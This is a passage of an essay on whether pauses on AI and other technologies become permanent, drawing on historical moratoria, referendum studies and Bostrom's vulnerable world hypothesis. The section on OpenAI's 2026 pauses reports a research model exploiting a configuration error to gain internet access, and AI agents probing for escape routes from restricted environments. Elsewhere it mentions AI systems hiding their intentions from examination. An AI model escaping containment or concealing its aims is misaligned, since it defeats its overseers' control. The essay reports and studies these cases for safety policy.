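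In a 2025 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that if any risky technology already exists, the safest rate of growth is typically above zero. This is a reason against stopping forever, but it doesn't imply that the current rate is the safest or that a temporary halt can't help.

The result also depends on a planner who responds well to danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn it. A participant in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of the 2020 model, argued that countries may pay for dangerous weapons no matter how rich they are, because they fear conquest. *Summary*, a forum post about Thorstad's paper, explains his objection that risk in the same model came from consumption, while the worst dangers probably come from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner made risk depend on technology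 in their 2024 version and believe it withstands his criticism. The fear of conquest is harder to answer, because their planner has no rivals.

In the model, even a perfect planner can give humanity a chance of lasting survival only if the benefits of consumption level off quickly enough as people get richer. Otherwise catastrophe is certain, and faster growth can make it come sooner. In that case, a society that stopped early, at a very safe level of technology, might last much longer than one that kept advancing.

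### The chance of recovery

Extinction also differs from stagnation in that no humans would be left to reverse it. Another intelligent species might evolve in the billion or so years that Earth stays habitable, but Bostrom thinks this is far from certain, and less likely if the catastrophe also killed the great apes. Such a species also might not value what we have reason to value.

A stagnant society still has people who could change course. Bostrom says anyone who predicts a permanent collapse has to explain why survivors would never rebuild civilization. For example, the catastrophe might have destroyed an essential resource, or left behind knowledge that lets tiny groups bring down any civilization that recovers. A permanent plateau needs an explanation too. People on a plateau would keep their cities, schools and most of their knowledge, so they should find it easier to resume progress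 than survivors who had to rebuild everything.

On the total view, the expected loss from a very long halt depends on how likely people are to restart development before an existential catastrophe occurs. Let *u* be the yearly chance that they restart, and *h* the yearly chance of such a catastrophe during the halt. If both are small and constant, the chance that they restart first is about *u*/(*u* + *h*).

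| Yearly chance of restarting | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Chance that people restart first |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | about 91% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | about 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.001% | about 91% |

In the second row, the halt is about half as bad as extinction. It would last 500 years on average, but that delay loses almost no value on the total view. In the last row, people restart only once in 10,000 years on average, yet the halt is less than a tenth as bad as extinction because the world is so safe in the meantime. A halt is as bad as extinction only if people have no chance of restarting, and nearly as bad if they are much more likely to die out first.

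The possibility of recovery also makes a pause worth a higher risk of hardening. In the earlier example, a pause lowered the transition risk from 30 to 10 per cent and was better under maxipok if the chance of hardening was below about 21 per cent. That calculation assumed that a hardened pause never ends. If people had an even chance of restarting before another catastrophe, and the delayed launch was just as safe, the limit would rise to about 42 per cent.

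## Have temporary halts on technologies stayed temporary?

The case for a pause depends partly on *q*, the chance that it becomes permanent. Past moratoria are the most direct evidence about that chance. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) divides them into halts that were soon lifted and halts that governments later turned into indefinite bans. Its examples of lifted halts include a 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research, a partial halt on genetic screening in 2013 and a 2014 moratorium on gain-of-function research. Its examples of lasting halts include a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, the bans on human cloning and on editing the human germline (the genes that pass to later generations), and Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, which the government announced for three months.

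Barnett puts the chance of an indefinite halt on advanced AI at between 10 and 50 per cent. He counts any legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no predictable end date, even if they don't last for ever. He also includes bans that nobody intended to be temporary. For both reasons, his range isn't an estimate of *q*.

Several of his cases turn out to be harder to classify than his division suggests.

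| Halt | Purpose | Condition for ending it | Who could end it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, 1974 | Avoid creating dangerous microbes | Better knowledge of the hazards, or good containment | The scientists themselves | They resumed in 1975 under safety rules |
| US funding for gain-of-function research, 2014 | Avoid accidents with more dangerous viruses | A new federal policy | The US government | It resumed funding in 2017 and suspended it again in 2025 |
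| Older German reactors, 2011 | Review safety after Fukushima | Three months | The government and parliament | Parliament voted to close every reactor |
| Nuclear tests, 1958 | Help negotiators agree on a test ban | No firm condition | Any of three governments | The Soviet Union resumed in 1961, and a treaty banned some tests in 1963 |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | Prevent unsafe births and respect moral objections | Usually none | Each country's legislature | Bans on cloning babies lasted, but some countries allowed cloning for research |
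| US trials of heritable genome editing, 2015 | Prevent the birth of children with edited genes | The end of each budget year | Congress | Congress kept renewing the ban |

### Halts that ended

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other American scientists asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms. They worried that the experiments might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics, produced toxins or carried genes from tumour viruses. They wanted the experiments to wait until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. They also asked for an international meeting early the next year to discuss what to do.

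That meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, California. Participants agreed that most of the work should resume, with stricter containment for riskier experiments, but that a few kinds of experiment should still wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as researchers gained experience and the early fears began to seem exaggerated.

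A local dispute about the same technology shows that a halt can be extended without becoming permanent. Harvard University planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, and in July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed a three-month moratorium on them, which it later extended. The council had also asked a board of local residents to study the question. In early 1977 the board recommended letting the research go ahead with some extra safeguards, and the council agreed that February.

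Gain-of-function research gives microbes new or stronger abilities, sometimes to find out how a virus might become more dangerous in nature. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding new projects that seemed likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or easier for mammals to catch. It said the halt would last until it had adopted a new policy. In December 2017, just over three years later, NIH resumed funding under a new system for reviewing such projects.

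Barnett's classification was reasonable when he wrote, but the halt returned in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until officials had written a stricter policy. The officials missed their 120-day deadline. The case now belongs less clearly with the short halts, whether it is counted as one halt that ended or as two halts more than seven years apart.

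The 2013 halt on genetic screening was much narrower. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told one company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports based on customers' DNA until it had permission. The FDA authorised one test in 2015 and reports on the risk of ten conditions in 2017. This looks more like ordinary product licensing than a moratorium on a technology, so it gives little evidence about pauses.

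### Did Germany's moratorium harden?

In Germany, a three-month halt came before the end of the country's whole nuclear power industry. Critics of pausing find this example the most useful, but the details make it less clear-cut.

A 2002 law committed Germany to giving up nuclear power, probably by the early 2020s. In late 2010, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' permitted lives by an average of 12 years. When the Fukushima accident began in Japan in March 2011, she suspended that extension for three months and had the oldest reactors shut down for a safety review.

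In May 2011, the government's reactor safety experts reported that German plants were better protected than Fukushima against power failures and floods. But an ethics commission recommended giving up nuclear power within a decade, and on 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. Eight reactors that were offline at the time never restarted. The last three closed in April 2023, a few months late because of an energy crisis.

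Germany's parliament deliberately chose a permanent nuclear phase-out, rather than letting the moratorium continue through neglect or delay. The phase-out was close to the policy Germany had had until a few months earlier. Nuclear power had been unpopular for decades, and parliament might have made the same choice after Fukushima even if the reactors had kept running.

The moratorium may still have made the choice easier. Closing a reactor that is already offline disrupts the electricity supply less than closing one that is running, and Germany had just spent three months without several of its reactors. Courts later found that the state of Hesse had acted unlawfully by ordering two reactors to shut down without giving their operator a proper hearing. By then the new law had ended the operator's right to run them, so they stayed closed.

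Barnett also describes a halt in US nuclear power that no legislature voted for. Companies can legally build nuclear plants, but capacity has been roughly flat since 1990, partly, he argues, because regulators can keep tightening the rules. High construction costs and cheap natural gas also discouraged building, and it is difficult to say how much of the halt was due to regulation.

### Deadlines that slipped

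Other cases are better evidence that a halt can outlast its planned end. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, California banned the cloning of human beings for five years. In 2002, before the ban expired, the legislature made it permanent.

In 1992, Congress suspended US nuclear tests for nine months. The law allowed a small number of tests afterwards, but President Clinton extended the moratorium, and the country then went more than 30 years without a nuclear explosion. American scientists found other ways to maintain existing weapons, including computer simulation, which made it easier to do without tests.

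The American ban on heritable genome editing expires every year unless Congress renews it, and Congress has done so repeatedly since December 2015. The ban is a condition on the FDA's budget that stops the agency from considering trials in which doctors would use embryos with deliberately altered, heritable genes. In 2019 a House subcommittee left the condition out, but the full committee restored it within weeks. An expiry date forces legislators to vote on renewing a ban, but the renewal may be a small part of a very large bill.

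There is no worldwide moratorium on heritable gene editing, although many countries prohibit it. After the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins in 2018, a group of scientists and ethicists proposed a moratorium of perhaps five years, after which each country could decide whether to allow particular uses. Paul Berg, who had helped start the 1974 halt, was among them. In 2025, three cell and gene therapy organisations asked for ten years instead.

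The best example of a missed review comes from whaling, an industry rather than a new technology. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. The rule required the commission to assess the effects and consider other limits by 1990. In 1994, the commission accepted a cautious method its scientists had developed for calculating safe catches, but it never used the method to set commercial limits above zero. Changing the rule takes a three-quarters majority, and many members had come to oppose whaling altogether. Norway, which had formally objected to the rule, resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the commission in 2019 to do the same.

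A halt can remain in force after the question that prompted it has received a usable answer. But a long halt isn't always a sign that this has happened. People may have learned that the activity is still dangerous, in which case the argument for waiting supports keeping the halt. Cloning a baby, for example, would still put the child at serious risk. The ban on cloning babies has lasted partly because the technique never became safe enough to create much pressure to lift the ban, and partly because many people would object even if it did.

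Legislatures have sometimes kept a ban on the uses they feared most while allowing others. Australia banned all human cloning in 2002 and required a review within three years. In 2006, after the review, parliament allowed scientists to clone embryos for research but kept the ban on cloning babies. In 2015, Britain made an exception to its ban on heritable genetic changes, letting doctors replace faulty mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, to prevent inherited disease. Classifying these bans simply as "indefinite" would leave out these changes.

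### A halt that ended too early

The 1958 nuclear test moratorium fits neither of Barnett's groups well. It covered underground tests as well as above-ground ones, and it collapsed before anyone signed a treaty. Barnett describes it as a halt on above-ground tests that became law in 1963.

The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 as they began negotiating a permanent ban. They had no agreement on inspections, and each government could resume testing. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower announced that the United States was free to resume, though it would give notice first. France, which had made no promise, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union began a large series of tests, which included the most powerful bomb anyone has ever exploded. The United States resumed testing underground two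 weeks later and in the atmosphere the following April.

The treaty that the three countries signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, so the countries could go on developing weapons. It was much less demanding than the moratorium had been. Governments could check compliance from a distance, so they didn't need the inspections they had failed to agree on. France and China didn't sign and carried on testing in the atmosphere for years.

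This moratorium shows that a pause on a technology can end too soon, as well as last forever. One participant can secretly prepare to resume, then end the pause before people have learned what they wanted to know. Those who kept to it may then be behind. In the earlier formula, such a pause has a low *q* but does little to reduce the transition risk, so a low chance of hardening is not by itself a reason to expect a pause to go well.

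### Bans that governments repealed

If governments sometimes repeal old bans, a halt that lasts for decades is not necessarily permanent. Nuclear power provides most of the examples.

Belgium passed a law in 2003 that prohibited new nuclear plants and limited existing reactors to 40 years of operation. Governments later extended the lives of several reactors, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, energy security became a much stronger argument for keeping them. In May 2025, parliament repealed the phase-out by a large majority, allowing new construction again. Sweden's parliament decided in 1980 to close all the country's reactors by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to let companies replace them.

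Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out law too late to keep most of its reactors open. Three of the seven had already closed, and two more shut down later in 2025, leaving two in operation. Their owner, the energy company Engie, had spent years planning for closure and didn't want to extend the reactors' lives further. After a parliament repeals a ban, it may take many years to replace closed plants, retired engineers and companies that have turned to other work, so the ban's effects may last longer than the law.

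Several American states made new nuclear plants conditional on progress with radioactive waste. California's 1976 law prohibits new plants until the federal government has approved a proven way to dispose of spent fuel permanently. The federal government has never opened a permanent site for spent fuel from power stations, and California's ban was still in force almost half a century later.

But a halt can end even when its condition looks impossible to meet. Wisconsin adopted a similar restriction in 1983, Kentucky in 1984 and West Virginia in 1996. Their legislatures later decided that the requirement for permanent disposal no longer mattered and dropped it in 2016, 2017 and 2022, although the federal government still had no permanent site.

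These reversals took between 22 and 33 years, so the repealed bans are better evidence against permanent stagnation than against lasting stagnation.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

OpenAI halted some of its own AI development twice in the summer and autumn of 2026, and both times it resumed within weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI attributes the pause to a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's own models, and to early evidence that a model called Astra might be extremely capable at hacking.

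The restart was gradual. When OpenAI published its account, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold while staff ran smaller experiments to see how models behaved. Many other uses of Astra were also on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems. As after Asilomar, work resumed under stricter rules, including new monitoring that the company estimated took roughly a fifth as much computing power as the model use it covered.

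The other pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI announced in late September that it was pausing training of its most capable models. The Korea Herald's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) reports that the company would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also expected to need to pause again as AI developed.

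BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that during the pause, OpenAI barred the models from the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before training resumed on 1 October. This resembles waiting that has quasi-option value, because OpenAI used the time to look for a specific danger, found some of it and changed its plans in response. The short pause left little time to study harder problems, such as whether a model's aims are safe.

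These pauses don't show that a government ban on AI would also be brief. OpenAI imposed the halts itself, decided when it had met its own conditions, and lost money while it waited. Its competitors had not agreed to stop. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic thought its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI therefore had strong reasons to resume, and no outside body was trying to prolong the pauses.

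The same independence makes it harder to know whether the company resumed too soon. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. BNN Bloomberg reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using, but that they had not verified this. These two cases fit Bostrom's view that a company's pause is the least likely kind to become permanent. Both pauses ended quickly, which is reassuring about the risk of permanence but isn't evidence that the danger had passed.

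### How long ordinary policies last

There have been too few moratoria to estimate reliably how often they are repealed, but political decisions in general are numerous enough to study statistically. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff traced what happened to more than 800 state policies that American voters had narrowly passed or rejected in referendums since 1900, to find out whether winning a vote still made a difference decades later.

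Simply comparing policies that passed with policies that failed would give the wrong answer. The ones that passed were usually more popular, so legislators might have adopted many of them anyway. He avoided this problem with a regression discontinuity design:

1. He took only referendums in which the result was within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing, usually 50 per cent.
2. A proposal that gets 50.5 per cent of the vote has almost the same support as one that gets 49.5 per cent, and something as arbitrary as the weather on polling day may decide which side of the line it falls on.
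3. If nothing else changes suddenly at the threshold, any sudden difference there in what happens later must come from passing the vote.

Passing a referendum made a policy more than 40 percentage points more likely to be in operation 20, 40 or 100 years later. After a century, just under 80 per cent of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40 per cent of those that barely failed. The gap between the two groups narrowed mostly in the first few decades, as supporters of rejected policies tried again and won. Freitas-Groff found similar patterns in smaller samples of legislation and of referendums outside the United States.

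Other research finds that supporters try again after a defeat. Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz (2023), in *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure*, used the same method to study local votes on preserving land. Places where a proposal barely failed later held about 0.5 more such referendums than places where one barely passed.

Freitas-Groff thinks policies persist mainly because people stop paying attention to them. Referendums usually take place when interest in a subject is unusually high, and afterwards politicians and voters turn to other things. He found no evidence that voters came to like a policy after living with it. If he is right, a ban could survive for decades after most people stopped supporting it, because nobody made repeal a priority.

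As a rough illustration, suppose that a fifth of such policies are repealed over a century at a constant rate, which implies a yearly chance of repeal of about 0.2 per cent. If a halt on a technology had the same chance of ending, and the yearly risk of existential catastrophe during the halt were 0.1 per cent, there would be about a two-in-three chance that development resumed before a catastrophe and a one-in-three chance that the halt lasted too long.

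The rate used in this calculation comes from policies that were mostly nothing like a ban on AI. The study covers state policies on taxes, elections, alcohol, public spending and many other matters. A company that dislikes one state's rules can often move to another, but it could not escape a worldwide ban by moving. A worldwide ban might also need a treaty, inspectors and the continuing agreement of rival governments, any of which could fail, whereas an ordinary state law can remain in force without them.

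The study also does not measure how often temporary halts become permanent. A typical law stays in force until someone repeals it, so the results are most relevant to an indefinite ban, and to a conditional halt if officials have lost interest in checking the condition. They are less relevant to a halt that lapses on a set date, although Congress's repeated renewals of the genome-editing ban show that such a halt can also last.

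Close votes may not be typical either. In a simulation, Freitas-Groff found that passing a policy had about a quarter less effect 100 years later if the policy had more than 55 per cent support, because many such policies would have passed later anyway. Policies that received more news coverage before the election, or directly affected more people, were less persistent. A ban on advanced AI would affect almost everyone and would probably stay in the news, which is a reason to expect more attempts to repeal it than the average state policy faces, though the attention might also help people who wanted to keep it.

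### Which halts ended, and why?

The share of these halts that lasted can't be used as an estimate of *q*, because the sample is too small and isn't random. Barnett gives examples rather than a complete list. Writers remember moratoria that were famous or controversial, and may overlook dozens of short halts by hospitals, companies and funding agencies that ended without much argument. They may also overlook activities that governments stopped long ago, because people no longer think of them as technologies on hold.

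The answer also depends on what counts as hardening. If a halt hardens whenever it lasts longer than planned, the Cambridge moratorium hardened, although the council lifted it after seven months. If a halt hardens only when it never ends, nobody can yet point to a confirmed case, because even the oldest of these bans has lasted only decades. The record can therefore help estimate the risk of a halt that lasts a generation, but it provides almost no direct evidence about one that lasts a million years.

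Still, in the halts that ended soon, people had usually set themselves a task they could complete, such as writing safety guidelines, creating a review system or securing a computer network. California's legislature, by contrast, was waiting for the federal government to solve a problem the state had little control over, and opponents of human cloning had moral objections that no experiment could answer.

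The people who could lift the short halts were also often involved in the work. The scientists at Asilomar wanted to return to their laboratories, and OpenAI wanted to train its next model. NIH funds research, and many of its grantees were asking it to decide. Their involvement helped end the halts, but it could equally have led them to resume the work before it was safe. A legislature or an international commission has less to gain from restarting, and opponents may need only a minority of votes to block it.

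A halt is also easier to keep when few people want the technology or when they have a substitute. Many laboratories wanted to use recombinant DNA, but very few people wanted to clone a child. When Germany gave up nuclear power, it could burn more coal and gas and build wind and solar farms. Weapons scientists could use simulations instead of tests. Belgium's politicians changed course after the substitutes for nuclear power had become more expensive and less secure.

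These features tend to occur together, so a handful of cases can't show which of them was decisive. Recombinant DNA research had a clear task, a committed group of researchers and growing demand, and its dangers turned out to be smaller than people had feared. This last fact may explain the outcome better than anything about how Berg and his colleagues designed the halt. If the early experiments had started an epidemic, the same scientists, following the same procedures, would probably have kept the moratorium.

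Advanced AI is more commercially attractive than anything the older halts covered. Recombinant DNA had almost no industry in 1974, and governments that restricted nuclear power gave up one source of electricity among several. AI companies and the countries that host them would have far more to gain from ending a halt, so an AI pause should be more likely to end, or to collapse as the test moratorium did. But the older halts also weren't responses to a danger that many experts thought could kill everyone. A government that took this danger seriously might demand much stronger evidence before allowing work to resume, and might enforce the halt much more strictly than anyone enforced a ban on cloning.

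The older bans also left the technology in use somewhere. While Germany closed its reactors, engineers in France, China and South Korea kept running theirs, and Belgium could see the results before it reversed its own nuclear phase-out. Critics of a ban can use other countries' experience as evidence, and governments have a reason to reconsider when their rivals succeed with the technology. A worldwide halt on AI would remove both that evidence and that reason, and no past moratorium shows how people would behave without them.

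## Could a halt last for ever?

Past moratoria can't show whether a halt could be permanent, so the argument has to rest on how a halt might become difficult to reverse and what could interrupt that process. Most of the proposed mechanisms explain a very long halt better than an endless one.

### A standard that nobody can meet

Governments might refuse to lift a halt on AI until developers had proved their systems safe. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett argues that a temporary halt would then continue by default. Many people worry that an AI system might hide its intentions even under close examination, and Barnett knows of no way to rigorously prove that a system isn't doing this. Without a breakthrough in understanding how AI models work internally, he thinks it would probably take companies decades, or perhaps centuries, to meet such a standard.

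A standard can be very hard to meet even if it doesn't require certainty. In Bostrom's 2026 model of safety testing, a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails each test 20 per cent of the time. Officials might require an unbroken run of passes long enough that a system at their risk limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of achieving it.

| Risk limit | Passes needed in a row | Time needed at one test a week |
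|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | about 3 months |
| 1% | about 300 | about 6 years |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | almost 60 years |
| Zero | no number is enough | for ever |

People will also disagree about when researchers have done enough. Barnett expects a significant share of the public to say at every stage that more work is needed, so any government that lifts a halt will do so against many people's wishes. One of his readers replied that experts could approve particular kinds of AI as evidence of their safety came in, without waiting for a verdict on the whole technology.

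An impossible standard can keep a halt in place only as long as people insist on the standard. For example, several American states barred new nuclear plants until conditions on nuclear waste were met, but eventually dropped those conditions even though no one had met them.

### Fear of a sudden jump

Progress could be very abrupt after a long halt because of the hardware overhang, and better algorithms would add to the effect. According to Barnett, the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. He also cites a very uncertain estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If both trends continued through a ten-year halt, the same budget would buy at least 100,000 times as much effective computation at the end as at the start.

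Barnett thinks people would foresee the jump that would follow lifting the halt, and might extend the halt to avoid it. But the jump would then be even larger the next time they considered lifting the halt. In an extreme case that Bostrom mentions, the halt lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, and nobody can control it any more.

Governments could prevent the build-up by halting work on chips and algorithms as well, but this would bring the halt closer to general stagnation. They could also restart by gradually raising the permitted size of training runs. Barnett thinks a very slow restart would have much the same effect as an indefinite halt. That may be true for people alive today, but on the total view a restart that takes 50 years is very different from no restart.

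### Interests and culture

A halt may attract supporters who don't care about the danger that prompted it. Barnett suggests that workers might want to keep their jobs, environmentalists might fear the effects of rapid growth, and cultural conservatives might want to protect traditional values. Proof that AI was safe would not satisfy these groups, because they would object to AI even if it worked as intended.

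He also thinks that after centuries under a stable regime, people might come to see technological stasis as natural and desirable. He cites Germany as evidence that governments can shape attitudes for a long time. East and West Germans had similar political cultures before the Cold War divided them, but long after reunification, easterners were still considerably more likely to vote for socialist politicians.

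The same example is also evidence against a permanent halt. East Germany's government had 40 years to shape its citizens' attitudes, but it still fell. Freitas-Groff's study of referendums also found no evidence that voters came to like a policy after living with it. Habit may keep a halt in place while nobody is paying attention to it, without making people unwilling to end it.

### Lost skills

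A long halt would make the technology harder to restart, because engineers would retire and companies would turn to other work, as with nuclear power in Belgium. Safety researchers would also lose practice, so people might become worse at judging whether to restart.

But people can recover lost skills. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), argues that humanity cannot "un-invent" things. If people forgot a dangerous discovery in physics, they would make it again once they resumed research. Anyone restarting AI research after a halt would probably have old papers and code, which the first AI researchers lacked. Losing skills might add decades to a halt, but it can't make one permanent unless something else also stops people from relearning them.

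### Repeated postponement

A halt could also continue because the people in charge always intend to end it later. Bostrom (2026) suggests two ways this could happen.

Hyperbolic discounting is the tendency to discount the near future much more steeply than the distant future. Bostrom's example is someone who has decided to go for a swim but hesitates at the edge of the cold water. A constant discount rate could explain this only if it were about 50 per cent a minute, and at that rate the swimmer would care about almost nothing that happened later in the day.

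Suppose the danger of launching a technology counts as an immediate loss of 10, and the later benefits are worth 15. Suppose also that people give everything in the future half its normal weight.

- A year before the launch, both the cost and the benefits are in the future. The launch seems to be worth 7.5 − 5, or 2.5, so people plan to go ahead.
- On the day, the cost counts in full. The launch now seems to be worth 7.5 − 10, or −2.5, so people postpone it for a year.

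The same thing happens every year, so they always plan to launch and never do.

A halt could also last for ever without anyone being inconsistent. If the people with influence are always fairly young and healthy, they may have good personal reasons to wait for decades. By then, a new cohort may have replaced them and have its own reasons to wait.

Bostrom gives no figures for this, but some can be calculated from his model of launch timing. Suppose a launch has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, more research won't reduce the risk, and leaders consider only their own life expectancy. With Bostrom's 3 per cent discount rate and no change in the quality of life, launching is better for people whose yearly chance of dying is above about 0.8 per cent. Americans reach that level at about 60. Leaders aged 50 would therefore want to launch in ten years, but by then another group of 50-year-olds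 might be in charge and want to wait ten more.

This depends on the leaders being young enough and the risk staying high. Many heads of government are already over 60. If research had lowered the risk to 9 per cent before stalling, even the 50-year-olds would want to launch immediately.

Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless postponement of either kind. He is more concerned about a single dominant developer or an international body with broad discretion over the launch date. Many proposals for a worldwide halt would create such a body.

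### The growing cost of enforcement

All these mechanisms assume that governments can keep a halt in force while they put off ending it. Barnett argues that this would get much harder as the technology became cheaper:

1. Based on an estimate by Carlsmith of how much computation the human brain performs, it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations. In 2023, that much computation cost about $1 million.
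2. Once somebody has trained such a system, other people can copy it cheaply. The brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so a human-level system might eventually run on a consumer device.
3. If an international ban made chips about ten times as expensive, normal progress could bring the price back down within about a decade.
4. Better algorithms often come from small experiments and published papers. To stop them, governments would have to police what is normally free speech.
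5. A country that broke the ban could become extremely rich, perhaps richer within a decade than the rest of the world combined.

He compares the last problem to tax havens. Governments would collect more tax if they all kept rates high, but some countries gain by undercutting the others, and repeated international efforts haven't stopped them. He concludes that a ban lasting more than a few decades would probably need a world government, and plausibly a worldwide police state, though he says this is uncertain. Setting up that government might require war against countries that refused to join.

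The table shows how quickly the problem could grow, using an illustrative cost of $10 billion to train a forbidden system when the ban begins.

| Time for the cost to halve | Cost reaches $10 million after | Cost reaches $10,000 after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 10 years | about 20 years |
| 2.5 years | about 25 years | about 50 years |
| 10 years | about 100 years | about 200 years |

If the banned system costs $10 billion to build, inspectors need to watch only a few governments and very large companies. At $10 million, they have to watch many thousands of organisations, and at $10,000 they have to watch individuals. Slowing improvements in chips and algorithms only postpones this, so a ban meant to last for ever has to stop those improvements entirely.

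Barnett's third step is the weakest. One reader pointed out that if chips cost ten times as much, the industry would sell fewer of them and have less money and less reason to improve them. Chip prices fell quickly in the past partly because the industry was profitable. A severe ban might therefore be closer to the bottom row of the table than the top. Another reader doubted the first step because it assumes that training methods will become as efficient as human learning. Barnett replied that they only need to become that efficient eventually, which they probably would if research continued during the ban.

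Barnett thought in 2023 that a long ban on advanced AI was fairly likely, putting the chance at 10 to 50 per cent. His estimate covers legal bans, and rules so strict that they amount to one, that have no predictable end date and delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with governments leaving developers alone. Such a ban needn't be permanent. By advanced AI, he means AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 per hour of equivalent human thought. He also discusses a ban that would prevent advanced AI from ever being built, but says he doesn't find such scenarios particularly plausible.

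### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Barnett's picture of a police state comes from a 2019 paper in which Bostrom asks how civilization could survive if a discovery made mass destruction easy. Bostrom imagines that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from every home. A few people would use the method and destroy many cities.

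The vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless it leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Governments can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law.
- Countries have no reliable way to solve global problems when their vital interests conflict.
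- People have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, though he doesn't claim that it is true. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical in his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He says he has yet to see data showing that small groups can do more and more damage with weapons, germs or computer hacking, and he warns against basing policy on extreme cases.

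Bostrom thinks that if the hypothesis is true, general protection would require much stronger policing and global governance. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI programs analyse the recordings, and officials investigate anything suspicious. He estimates that at about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1 per cent of the world's economic output. No country could opt out, because a single unmonitored laboratory might be enough to cause a disaster.

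Unlike Barnett, Bostrom wants to know what would make it safe for research to continue, not how to halt it. But governments able to stop every misuse of a technology could probably also stop its development. They would have less need for a permanent ban, though, because they could prevent reckless developers from racing ahead while a careful project continued. They would still have to make the technology itself safe.

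Bostrom warns that despots could use surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. Even a surveillance system that governments built only for emergencies would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on.

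In 2013, Bostrom warned that such monitoring could lead to permanent stagnation or to a technologically mature world under repressive rule. Enforcement could therefore cause an existential catastrophe whether or not it stopped the technology.

In the 2019 paper, Bostrom suggests designing surveillance so that several independent groups must agree before anyone can use it, though he doesn't know how well this would work. He says the hypothesis gives people a reason to strengthen policing and global governance, but other considerations might outweigh this reason. The essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* presented his plan as a solution to every dangerous technology. When a reader objected that Bostrom also discusses the dangers of surveillance, its author agreed that the wording had been careless.

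### Would governments drop the ban first?

One reader replied to Barnett that if a lasting ban requires total surveillance, governments might give up the ban rather than impose the surveillance. The reader thought that global totalitarianism was extremely unlikely, and that people and states would almost certainly prefer unpaused AI to it. On this view, a pause would add very little to the danger of totalitarian rule, even if an indefinite pause couldn't survive without such rule.

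Barnett answered that totalitarian government has been common. About 26 per cent of the world's population lives in closed autocracies, and Hitler, Stalin and Mao ruled some of the most influential states of the last century. He could understand why someone would call a global totalitarian government improbable, but not why they would call it extremely unlikely.

His examples show that some governments would accept total surveillance, but a worldwide ban would need almost all of them to accept it. The reader's argument is therefore a good reason to expect a ban to fail before it leads to a global police state. The argument is weaker if governments never face the choice all at once, since they might tighten a ban every few years as the technology got cheaper, in steps that each seemed small. Bostrom also thinks society could drift into near-total surveillance simply because it was convenient,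 and governments could then use it to enforce a ban.

Fear could also change the choice. Bostrom expects that if terrorists destroyed a few cities, the public would support very harsh measures, including imprisoning many innocent people. Without such clear evidence of danger, he thinks the political will might never appear. An effective ban on AI would prevent the disasters that might otherwise keep people willing to accept the sacrifices it requires.

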